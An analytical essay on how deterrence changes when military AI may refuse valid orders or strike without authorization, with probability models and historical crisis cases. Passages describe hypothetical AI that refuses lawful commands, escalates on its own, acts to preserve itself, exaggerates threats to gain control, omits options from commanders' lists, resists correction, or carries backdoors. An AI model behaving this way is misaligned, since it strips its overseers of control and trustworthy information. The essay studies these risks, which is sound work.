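# Deterrence when military AI may not be reliably aligned to its own state

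## Deterrence and the assumption that forces obey

Deterrence is the practice of preventing an act by convincing the other side that the harm it would suffer, usually from retaliation, will outweigh its gains. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the early Cold War, and governments also use it to prevent invasions, blockades and cyberattacks. Theorists developed the idea around forces in which people carried out orders. Military AI, meaning an AI system that advises on, directs or carries out the use of force for a state, now does part of that work and may not do what its state wants.

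In an invented case, state B wants an island that belongs to state A, and A has warned for years that it will destroy B's air bases if B attacks. B attacks anyway and sinks half of A's fleet in harbour. A's president orders the strike. The order is genuine, it reaches the AI that runs A's missile force, the AI interprets it correctly, and the launchers work. But the AI launches no missiles and only sends a message recommending a ceasefire.

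By then A's threat has already failed, since its purpose was to keep B from attacking at all. Deterrence depends on what B expects beforehand. If B had learned from a spy that A's AI would refuse the order, the threat would have deterred B less, however determined the president was. But a disobedient AI that B did not suspect would have deterred B as well as an obedient one until the president gave the order.

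### The vocabulary of threats

A's promise to destroy air bases is deterrence by punishment. B could still take the island, but it should not want to accept the damage that would follow. Deterrence by denial reduces the attacker's hope of success. If A had mined the strait and lined the beaches with anti-ship missiles, B might have decided not to attack because the landing would probably fail.

Compellence is the attempt to make an adversary stop or undo something it is already doing. The United States tried it in October 1962, when its navy blockaded Cuba to get Soviet missiles off the island. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in distinguishing deterrence, which upholds the status quo, from compellence, which tries to change it. She adds that this distinction is partly a Western habit,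 and that Russian strategists see a continuum across peace and war.

Credibility is how likely the target thinks a state is to carry out its threat. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb partly for that reason. A threat also needs assurance, the promise that the punishment will not come if the target complies. A target that expects to be punished either way has no reason to comply.

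Second-strike capability is the ability to survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. Missile submarines are the usual example because they are hard to find. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can attack without being devastated in return, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position during the later decades of the Cold War.

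Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Two states that keep their nuclear bombers on open runways lack it, because whichever side waits may lose all its bombers on the ground. Putting the nuclear weapons on submarines instead removes the pressure to strike first.

### Where the theory relies on obedience

All these terms treat a state as a single actor. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because of "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" (quoted in Zatsepina 2026, *Waltzing into uncertainty*). The calculation is easy if B can count the missiles A would have left after an attack and work out the damage they could do. But this tells B only what A's forces could do. To predict what A will do, B has to assume that A's forces will carry out the government's threat when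 ordered to and hold fire when not.

Writers on credibility have worried mostly about whether leaders would carry out their threats. An article in War on the Rocks explains the standard problem that nuclear retaliation may be irrational once the attack has happened, and that using nuclear weapons carries a stigma, so the rival may not believe the threat. The article argues that automating the launch avoids this problem because the irrationality does not affect computers "unless it is integrated into their programming". Deterrence then depends on trust that the machine will obey, rather than on belief in the president's will. That trust is fairly reasonable for software that follows fixed rules. But engineers train modern AI models on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and Lonergan points out that even engineers find it hard to reconstruct how such a model reached a given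 decision. A model could therefore have a reluctance to retaliate that nobody intended.

Assurance also depends on obedience, because B must trust that the other state's forces will not strike if B holds back. Lonergan argues that autonomy may make threats more credible if a state can signal it effectively, but that it may also destroy reassurance when a state delegates decisions to AI agents in ways it cannot easily reverse. The adversary's uncertainty about whether the state can revoke that delegation is enough to have this effect. Stability depends on obedience too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* holds that war between states in a stable relationship should come only if one of them deliberately chooses it. An AI that opens fire unprompted breaks that condition, because no government has chosen war. B's two doubts can be written as probabilities, where r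 is the probability of retaliation after an attack and u is the probability of a strike even though B has held back. A disobedient AI can lower r, raise u, or do both.

People were never perfectly obedient either, and officers in past crises have both declined to act and exceeded their instructions. But human disobedience tends to be scattered. Suppose that A has 100 launch crews, each with one missile and an independent 5% chance of refusing to launch. About 95 missiles would fly, and it is practically impossible that none would. If copies of one AI model ran all 100 launchers instead, and there were a 5% chance that the model refuses this kind of order, the average would still be 95 missiles, but there would be a 5% chance that none fly. An attacker who cares about the best case would not treat these two forces as equal.

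### What alignment to the state means

An AI is aligned to its state if it reliably does what the state's legitimate command intends, including when that means not using force. The legitimate command is the people whom the state's own law entitles to order force, so an AI that obeys a mutinous general or an intruder with stolen codes is not aligned. The AI must also follow the intent of an order, not just its wording. For example, an order to cut off an island's supplies does not permit bombing a neutral port, even if the bombing would cut them off.

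Reliability in the engineer's sense is separate from alignment. A guidance system that hits its target 99 times in 100 is reliable, even if the AI choosing the targets does not choose the ones its commanders intend. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly, and are slow to adopt AI in critical roles where they cannot fully validate it. This is a good reason to expect fewer crude failures, but a weaker reason to expect alignment. Tests can show whether a missile hits its target, but they can hardly reproduce the moment when an AI receives a real order to kill a great many people.

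An AI that is aligned with its command can still act unlawfully. If a commander orders an attack on a working hospital and the AI carries it out, the AI has done what the command intended and has taken part in a crime. (If the state's own law voids the order, it is debatable whether the command was legitimate at all.) A weapon's autonomy does not settle whether it is lawful either. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. They report that Austria and Pakistan interpret existing humanitarian law as requiring human control and judgment, while the United States denies that it does. Two governments could therefore field the same well-aligned weapon and disagree about whether it is legal.

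Many AI researchers use "alignment" without a qualifier to mean alignment to humanity at large. This conflicts most sharply with alignment to a state over nuclear retaliation. An AI that launches after an enemy strike follows its state's declared policy but kills millions of people, many of whom had no say in the attack. An AI with a strong enough aversion to mass death would refuse. People who prefer an AI that would refuse on moral grounds have to accept that it makes a poor deterrent if rivals find out.

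A developer's intentions can also affect whether a military AI obeys the state. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic remove safeguards from its model Claude, and the company refused, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which draws on BBC reporting. That dispute was between a company and a ministry, but such limits become a question of alignment to the state when they are built into the model and take effect during an operation.

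### Refusal, unauthorized escalation and the AI's own goals

The AI in the island case refused a valid order that it had received and understood. The president would have seen the same result if jamming had blocked the order, the AI had mistaken it for a drill, or a valve had stuck. Those are technical faults, which better engineering would fix. The failure was a refusal if the missiles would still not have launched with clear communications, a correct reading of the order and working equipment.

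Unauthorized escalation is a use of force, or a step towards it, that raises the level of the conflict and that the state's command did not order or permit. It would be unauthorized escalation if A told its AI only to shadow B's warships and the AI sank one because its planning favoured an early shot. If A's rules allow the AI to fire on incoming missiles, and it fires at a flock of birds because a sensor misidentified them as a missile, that is a fault rather than unauthorized escalation, since the AI stayed within its permission and acted on bad data. A shot that A authorized in advance is not unauthorized escalation either, even if granting that authority was unwise.

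The usual categories of escalation do not fit such an act well. Zatsepina distinguishes deliberate escalation, in which a side intentionally crosses a threshold; accidental escalation, which results from malfunctions and other unforeseen events; and inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts on purpose but fails to foresee that its opponent will see the act as escalatory. A's government would call the sinking an accident, but nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and the crew of another B ship, watching a well-aimed torpedo, would think the attack was deliberate.

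An AI may also pursue goals that its state did not give it and would not endorse, and it may refuse orders or escalate as a means to them. An AI whose training had left it with a drive to keep itself running might hold back missiles because B's reply would destroy its data centre, or might exaggerate B's preparations so that A gives it more control. Because it might also obey every order for years, it is harder to detect than an AI with a fixed scruple, which a realistic enough exercise could reveal. Unlike an ordinary mechanical fault, it may also work around attempts to correct it. If it succeeds, the state has suffered a loss of control, meaning that it can no longer direct, stop or correct its own AI.

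These tests all depend on what happened inside the system. A's engineers may need months to apply them, and B may never be able to, because it sees only whether the missiles flew.

### What militaries use AI for in 2026

The best-documented use is in targeting and intelligence. In its 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, the US military relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and other data and speeds up target selection. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven. According to TVN24, people who spoke to the BBC said analysts gave satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The Pentagon has since confirmed that it stopped using Anthropic's products,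 and it has contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's statement at a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both officials were promoting the programme, so "helping" may cover anything from choosing targets to administrative work. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before Congress were concerned about this kind of pace. They warned that human approval at the end may not amount to control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone could intervene.

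Nuclear forces also use AI, mostly in tasks removed from the decision to fire. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, collected reports of AI in Chinese missile guidance and early-warning platforms, Indian missile manufacturing, and US maintenance, diagnostics and stockpile management. Much of her evidence comes from technical journals, media and industry, so it is a better guide to the kinds of use to expect than to whether a given system is in service.

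Accounts differ on how quickly militaries are bringing AI into nuclear command and control. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, say that nuclear uses are a lower priority for the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Both accounts may be right, since Kimball writes in general terms as an advocate of arms control, while Scharre and Depp are describing one department's priorities.

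In roles like these, a misaligned AI would seldom be given an order it could refuse, but it could still shape what commanders see. Kimball worries about officers under pressure who receive a list of possible responses from an algorithm, and an AI that writes the list can leave an option out.

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have given AI the authority to launch. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), The News International's account of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that AI is believed to be confined to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. The most direct denial comes from a weaker outlet, Pravda.Ru, whose *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* relays the South China Morning Post. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven nuclear-armed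 states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. All of this evidence depends on what governments choose to disclose, and Saalman found that China and India have released little about how they command their nuclear forces.

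## The always/never requirement applied to forces run by AI

Nuclear planners worried about disobedient forces long before AI. They wanted weapons that would always work when the legitimate command ordered their use, which supports credibility, and would never go off otherwise, which supports assurance. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these requirements the always/never dilemma. Feaver told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that rivals who think a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable have a strong reason to strike early. He also warned that a single unauthorized detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilization.

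Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, include detecting an attack in the "always" requirement, since a force that does not notice an attack will not retaliate. The requirement therefore also applies to an AI that only processes warning data.

### Positive control, negative control and locks

Positive control measures, such as radio links that survive a nuclear blast, help a force carry out a genuine order. Negative control measures, such as coded locks or storing warheads away from their missiles, prevent a launch without one.

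Suppose a surprise attack kills A's president and cuts every line to the missile crews. If A's command is assertive, meaning that it favours negative control, the crews cannot launch without a code from the centre. The force fails safe, but B escapes retaliation. If A's command is delegative, the crews already have everything they need to launch, so they can retaliate, but they could also have launched before any attack.

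Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications) that every state gives its forces the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, and that states differ in when they do so. British submarine crews have all the information they need to launch, even in peacetime. Pakistan probably keeps tight central control in peacetime but would hand usable weapons to its units early in a war with India, because its communications might not survive. Units with little practice would then be handling nuclear weapons in the middle of a war. China seems to wait until after it has suffered a nuclear strike, which it can do only if its communications survive the strike. Narang admits that much of this is inference, because states keep their command systems secret.

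The United States relied partly on predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that such a commander must have everything a legitimate launch order requires, because a lock that needed the president's code would defeat the purpose. He could therefore make an unauthorized launch look genuine to everyone below him.

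Coded locks do the opposite by keeping a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The journalist Eric Schlosser, in an article that Common Dreams (2014) republished, traces them to a visit to NATO bases in December 1960. The physicist Harold Agnew saw German pilots sitting in planes loaded with American nuclear bombs, guarded only by one American sentry with a rifle. The Kennedy administration then had engineers put the locks, called permissive action links, on the arming lines of the weapons in Europe. In early versions, two people each held half of a four-digit code, and a skilled technician with a stolen weapon could still unlock it within a few hours. Later versions take six digits and disable the weapon after repeated wrong entries. Narang notes that even modern locks can only delay unauthorized use, since someone with enough time might bypass them.

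For years the Air Force and the Navy kept coded switches, known as permissive action links, off the weapons solely in their custody. They argued that the right code might not arrive in a national emergency, and one general warned that the locks would let a knowledgeable saboteur "dud" the whole force of Minuteman missiles. Schlosser writes that American missiles got the switches in the early 1970s, and several of his sources told him that the code at every Minuteman site was 00000000, which the Air Force denies. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that an earlier version of this story, by the former launch officer Bruce Blair, confused permissive action links with a different kind of control. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, cites Blair as giving a later date for the switches, 1977, and as holding that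 control of the most destructive weapons leaned "much more strongly toward always".

If the story of the zeros is true, it illustrates what Feaver calls the paradox of control. Tighter restrictions give subordinates a stronger incentive to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

### A model of the rival's choice

The two halves of the requirement correspond to r and u, the two probabilities that B has to estimate. If B attacks, it gains G and loses D with probability r, so its average result is G − rD. If B holds back, it gains nothing and still loses D with probability u, so its average result is −uD. Holding back is better for B when −uD is greater than G − rD. This rearranges to:

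(r − u) × D > G

B compares how likely a strike is if it attacks with how likely one is if it doesn't. The table works through three kinds of AI with G = 10 and D = 100. The numbers are all assumed and only illustrate how the model behaves.

| A's force | r | u | B attacks | B holds back | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 0.9 | 0 | −80 | 0 | Hold back |
| AI that often refuses | 0.3 | 0 | −20 | 0 | Hold back |
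| AI that often strikes unprovoked | 0.9 | 0.85 | −80 | −85 | Attack |

The AI that often refuses still deters, and if u were zero it would deter as long as r stayed above 0.1. Deterrence holds at such a low r because D is ten times what B hopes to gain. A threat to bomb a few air bases might have a D of only 20, and then r would have to exceed 0.5. A nuclear threat can therefore deter despite far more refusal than a conventional one.

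The AI that often strikes unprovoked is just as likely to retaliate as the obedient one, but it does not deter B. B expects to be struck whether or not it attacks, so it attacks to gain the island.

In the formula, a rise in u weakens deterrence as much as an equal fall in r. But refusal does no harm until B attacks and A gives the order, while a high u does harm even when deterrence works. If r is 0.9 and u is 0.5, B still holds back, because 40 is more than 10. Yet B loses 50 on average even if it keeps the peace, and A has an even chance of starting a war its government did not choose. The risk also grows with time, so an AI with a 1% chance each year of striking unprovoked has about a 26% chance of doing so within thirty years.

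The model understates the danger of a high u in one respect, because it leaves out what B might gain by destroying A's weapons. Suppose that B wants nothing from A, so G is zero, and believes that u is 0.2, but could cut its chance of suffering a strike to 0.15 by attacking A's launchers. B's expected loss is then 20 if it waits and 15 if it attacks. This gives B a reason to attack even though it has no quarrel with A, so crisis stability is lost.

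### One disposition behind both errors

In a force that people operate, different equipment and procedures serve the "always" and "never" requirements. The United States could add locks against unauthorized launches and radio links so that orders would get through. These measures sometimes interfered with each other, as the Air Force complained, but engineers could work on them one at a time.

When an AI decides whether to fire, both errors come from the same learned disposition. Suppose the AI in effect scores each situation by how strongly it favours using force, and fires when the score passes a threshold. Valid orders score 2 on average and tense moments without an order score 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. These figures are also assumed, and a real model need not contain an explicit score. If B treats the next tense moment as the test, the two firing rates can serve as r and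 u.

| Threshold | Fires on a valid order (r) | Fires without an order (u) | (r − u) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 48 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 16 |

If engineers see the AI fire without orders in exercises and train it to be more cautious, it also refuses valid orders more often. Chatbot developers have met a mild version of this problem, since models trained to refuse dangerous requests often refuse harmless ones too.

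All four thresholds deter B when G is 10. The most cautious AI refuses about five valid orders in six, but it strikes unprovoked only about once in 700 tense moments. If A cares about avoiding an accidental war, it is the best of the four, provided G is small compared with D. If G were 20, the most cautious AI would no longer deter B.

Training against one error does not have to worsen the other. If the AI became better at telling valid orders from everything else, so that valid orders scored 4 on average, a threshold of 2 would give a 98% chance of obeying a valid order and a 2% chance of firing without one. But engineers cannot tell by inspecting a trained model whether training has improved its judgment or only made it more reluctant to fire. They would have to infer this from exercises, which the AI might recognise as exercises.

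In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general, expects that enforcing what AI agents must not do will be far harder than directing them towards particular tasks. This is his judgment, not an experimental result. If he is right, AI will find "never" harder to meet than "always". That is the worse problem for deterrence, because unprovoked strikes do more damage than refusals.

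A lock outside the AI can partly separate the two errors. If the missile will not arm without a code that only A's president can send, engineers can train the AI to be very obedient and worry less about its eagerness to fire. But the lock cannot make a reluctant AI fire, and it brings back the old problem that the code may not arrive. An AI that is supposed to retaliate after the president's death has to hold the code itself, just as the predelegated commanders had to hold everything they needed to launch.

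### Copies that fail together

If the chance of refusal rises to 10% in the earlier comparison of 100 launch crews with 100 copies of one model, the crews launch about 90 missiles, and the total falls below 80 less than once in a thousand times. The copies launch all 100 missiles nine times in ten and none one time in ten.

If a few missiles are enough to cause the damage D, the crews make retaliation practically certain once the order comes, and the copies make it 90% likely. By the arithmetic above, that difference alone should hardly matter to B. However, the 10% reflects B's uncertainty about one fact, whether this model would refuse. If B stole a copy and ran it through simulated launch orders, it might find out, and r would then go to nearly 0 or nearly 1. An outsider who had planted a backdoor in the model, meaning hidden behaviour the outsider can trigger, would not even need to steal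 it. Spying on 100 crews could never tell B that all of them would refuse. The general who feared that a saboteur could turn the whole Minuteman force into duds was also worried about a single point of failure shared by every missile.

Shared failure has a more mixed effect on unauthorized strikes, making them less likely but larger. Suppose that each of 100 crews controls one missile and has an independent 0.1% chance of launching it without an order during a crisis. The chance that at least one crew launches is then about 9.5%, and almost always only one would. If copies of one model replaced the crews and all failed together, the chance of an unauthorized launch would be only 0.1%, but any such launch would involve all 100 missiles. B might hold its fire after a single missile that A immediately disowned, but it could hardly do so after a hundred.

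Copies of one AI model also weaken the two-man rule, under which no one can use a nuclear weapon alone. If each of two officers has a 1 in 100 chance of going along with an improper launch, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. Two copies that receive the same data would tend to make the same mistake, so the chance would stay close to 1 in 100.

Copies would not always behave identically. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, and a copy on a submarine that has lost contact for a week has different information from a copy in a silo. The all-or-nothing figures are therefore an extreme case. They fit best when the behavior comes from something the model acquired in training, such as an aversion to mass killing, because every copy has it wherever A installs it.

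### Whether mixed models and human crews restore independence

A state could reply that it need not rely on one model. If A divides its 100 launchers among five models that each refuse independently with probability 0.1, the chance that no launcher fires falls from 10% to 1 in 100,000.

This result depends on the models being independent. Their developers may have used similar data and training methods, and A would have tested them all against the same doctrine. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five share a reluctance to launch, and the rest of each model's 10% chance of not launching is independent. The chance that no missile flies is then about 5%, and would still be about 5% if A bought fifty models.

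Extra models also increase the chance that at least one strikes without an order, from 0.1% with one model to about 0.5% with five. A could avoid this by making the models vote and requiring three of the five to agree before a launch. If their faults were independent, they would block a valid order less than 1% of the time, and the chance of an unauthorized launch would be about 1 in 100 million. So voting improves both halves of the requirement, which a lock cannot do. But again the benefit shrinks if the models share their faults, and the device that counts the votes is a new single point of failure. Shanahan warns that groups of advanced models working together may produce opaque and surprising results, which would be a problem if the voting models could influence one another.

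Human crews are probably more independent of an AI than a second AI would be. If people ran 20 of the 100 launchers and the AI refused, about 18 missiles would still fly, enough to deter if a few missiles cause the damage D. But the crews are independent only if they do not rely on the same AI for information. Experts at the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) pointed to a considerable literature on people who follow a machine's directions even when they can see reasons not to. Shanahan expects this tendency to be worse under the stress of a crisis. If the AI wrongly labelled a genuine launch order as a forgery, the crew might well not launch.

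Human crews can also fail together. Schlosser's article in Common Dreams reports that the entire missile wing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana failed a safety inspection in August 2013, and that the Air Force later decertified 34 launch officers there for cheating on proficiency exams. The calculation therefore idealized crews by treating them as independent. Still, a scandal at one base would not affect every crew, while a trained aversion could affect every copy of an AI.

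A human-run reserve does not reduce u, because the AI still controls the other 80 launchers. To reduce u, A has to put people or a lock between the AI and the launch, which makes the launch slower and dependent on communications. Feaver told the Senate that removing people from the launch sequence altogether had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of leaders had thought it extremely foolish. He reasoned that people bring risks of their own but can also notice and correct problems. The American experts at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI could safely be added to nuclear command systems. Without them, a state that mixed AI with human crews would have trouble telling whether its crews could still notice the AI's mistakes.

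## Unauthorized action and refusal in past crises

Some officers in past crises have caught mistakes, as Feaver expects of people in the launch sequence, and others have brought their countries closer to war by acting without orders. Their departures from what the command intended fall into four kinds. The first is an honest mistake in trying to follow orders. The second is initiative within vague orders, where a subordinate settles a matter the orders leave open. The third is open insubordination, which is knowingly doing what the command does not want. The fourth is refusal of a valid order, as in the island case.

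### An honest mistake over Siberia

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby flew an American U-2 spy plane towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights obscured his view and his compass was unreliable, and he strayed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, in north-eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the United States sent F-102 fighters to protect him. According to a press report on the National Security Archive's website, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered this without knowing that the F-102s carried nuclear missiles. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska.

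Secretary of State Dean Rusk expected Moscow to make a loud fuss, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), and President Kennedy decided to say nothing publicly unless the Soviets did. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, raised the flight in a letter the next day, which Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes. He asked whether the Soviets could not easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". In a reply that UMBC (a university in Maryland) reprints for schools, Kennedy said that the plane had carried no weapons or cameras and that the pilot had gone wrong on his way back from the Pole. That explanation came a day after the flight, so it cannot be what kept anyone from firing on Maultsby.

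### Initiative when the commander is out of reach

On the same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs the decision in Air & Space Forces Magazine from the recollections of the Soviet officers involved. The night before, General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island, had told Moscow that his air defences would fire if the Americans struck. The next morning he told his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly, and his deputies knew that nobody was to shoot at an American plane without his order.

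Anderson had been photographing missile sites for over an hour when unit commanders began asking for permission to shoot. Pliev, who had kidney disease and had been up all night, had gone to rest. A radar operator warned that the plane would be back over the American base at Guantanamo in five minutes. Pliev's deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, gave the order to fire and told another general, "I guess we'll both answer for it."

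Plokhy calls Grechko's action a breach of explicit orders, which would make it insubordination, though a mild form. Grechko was responsible for air defence, could not reach his commander, and was trying to protect the missiles, as he had been sent to do. His action was somewhere between insubordination and initiative, and an engineer deciding whether an AI had disobeyed would often face the same ambiguity.

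American officials believed that only Soviet crews operated the type of missile that shot down a U-2 over Cuba. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* record the discussion among Kennedy and his advisers, known as ExComm. Kennedy called the shootdown an escalation and asked how it fitted with the conciliatory message Khrushchev had sent the night before. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, did not know how to interpret it. One adviser argued that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire on its own, but that a Russian crew firing one of these missiles "is not any accident". The officials wrongly assumed that the Soviet crew was obeying Moscow.

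Khrushchev did not get a much better account from his own side. His defence minister reported to him more than sixteen hours after the shootdown. Ivanov and Malinovsky's *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) gives the motive (to keep the photographs from the Americans) but does not identify who gave the order. In his *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which used code names for both men, Malinovsky rebuked Pliev only for having been "too hasty".

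### How close submarine B-59 came to firing

Late that night, American destroyers forced a Soviet diesel submarine, B-59, to the surface in the Sargasso Sea. It was one of four sent towards Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack holed the hull. A captain who was under water and out of contact therefore had to decide whether the explosions around him were an attack.

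The Americans had told Moscow that they would drop harmless charges as a signal to surface, but the Soviet captains say the message never reached them. Some American sailors also acted on their own initiative. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, told a conference in 2002 that his crew resented having to use only practice charges and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they would go off beside the submarine's hull.

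The story that B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes about four hours of explosions, temperatures of 45 to 50°C in the compartments and officers fainting from bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff and thought war might already have begun. He ordered the torpedo officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after consulting the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

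Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, told the story differently in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced. Planes with searchlights flew low over it, firing cannon alongside it, and Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. While a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

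Arkhipov's own 1997 account does not mention a nuclear weapon or any role of his own. He said only that a commander in that position could have dived without thinking and then believed he was at war. He was also complaining about journalists he thought were defaming the navy, so his silence on these points proves little.

There are good reasons for doubt. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov, one of those commanders, was never aboard B-59, so his later version is hearsay. He also places the incident on the surface, while Orlov places it under water. Even a captain who wanted to fire may not have been able to. Svetlana Savranskaya, who interviewed Ketov, says two other officers would have had to confirm the launch. On another of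 the submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered torpedoes prepared, and the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo told him it could not be armed without permission from headquarters.

*New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have prompted the commanders to contemplate nuclear use more than once. Savitsky probably panicked and may well have called for the torpedo, but no account describes the crew as about to launch it. Orlov himself thought an accident was the greater danger. The Americans did not know the submarine carried nuclear weapons, so they inferred nothing about them when it surfaced.

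### Open insubordination in Manchuria

The Kwantung Army was the Japanese force that guarded Japan's railway through Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On 18 September 1931 a group of its officers, led by Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, arranged for a small bomb to explode beside the track near Mukden and blamed Chinese saboteurs. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The army attacked the Chinese garrison that night and held the city by morning. Tokyo had sent a general to restrain the plotters, but they took him out for the evening. The cabinet then decided to keep the fighting from spreading, but the Kwantung Army advanced anyway. The commander in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's sanction, and the cabinet approved the funding afterwards.

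Japan's rivals knew that Tokyo was divided and acted on that knowledge. Zhang Xueliang, who ruled Manchuria, told his troops not to resist, and China appealed to the League of Nations. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, thought that Japan's foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, opposed the army and might rein it in if Washington did not humiliate him, so Stimson avoided public pressure. The civilian government fell in December. By February 1932 the army had taken Manchuria's main cities, and Stimson responded by refusing to recognize the conquest. Nobody court-martialled the plotters, and Itagaki later became minister of war.

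### Refusal at Pristina and a doubtful case near Moscow

In June 1999, as NATO troops prepared to enter Kosovo, about 200 Russian peacekeepers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airfield at Pristina. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements. He ordered the British general Mike Jackson, who commanded the NATO force, to block the runway. Jackson writes in his memoir, *Soldier* (2007), that he told Clark he would not start the Third World War for him. Both men called their superiors. The British government backed Jackson, and the American government did not insist on the order.

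It is debatable whether General Jackson disobeyed when he refused General Clark's order to block the runway at Pristina airport in 1999. NATO members kept the right to refer such orders to their own governments, so he could refuse an alliance order while still obeying Britain. An AI shared by an alliance would raise the same question of whose orders determine whether it has disobeyed. The Russians saw only that nobody blocked the runway, which they would also have seen if Clark had never wanted it blocked. Russian reinforcements did not come because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria denied their airspace to Russian transports.

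Moscow's side of the episode was also unclear. The Russian foreign minister called the deployment a mistake and said the troops would leave, but they stayed, and President Yeltsin promoted their general.

Stanislav Petrov is the most famous refuser, although nobody had ordered him to fire anything and at most he refused to follow a standing procedure. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, say that he took this for a computer error and did not report it up the chain. Petrov later said that he did report it, as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system, which had in fact mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.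 It is unclear how much depended on his decision. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no one officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because the leadership would have wanted confirmation from other sources. The Americans did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

### Why the 1962 incidents did not escalate

The records do not support the idea that the rivals stayed calm in 1962 because each could believe that the other's subordinates had acted alone. In the earlier model's terms, the shootdown over Cuba raised Washington's estimate of u, the chance of an unprovoked strike. But Kennedy's advisers attributed the increase to Moscow's intentions, and several wanted to destroy the missile site at dawn.

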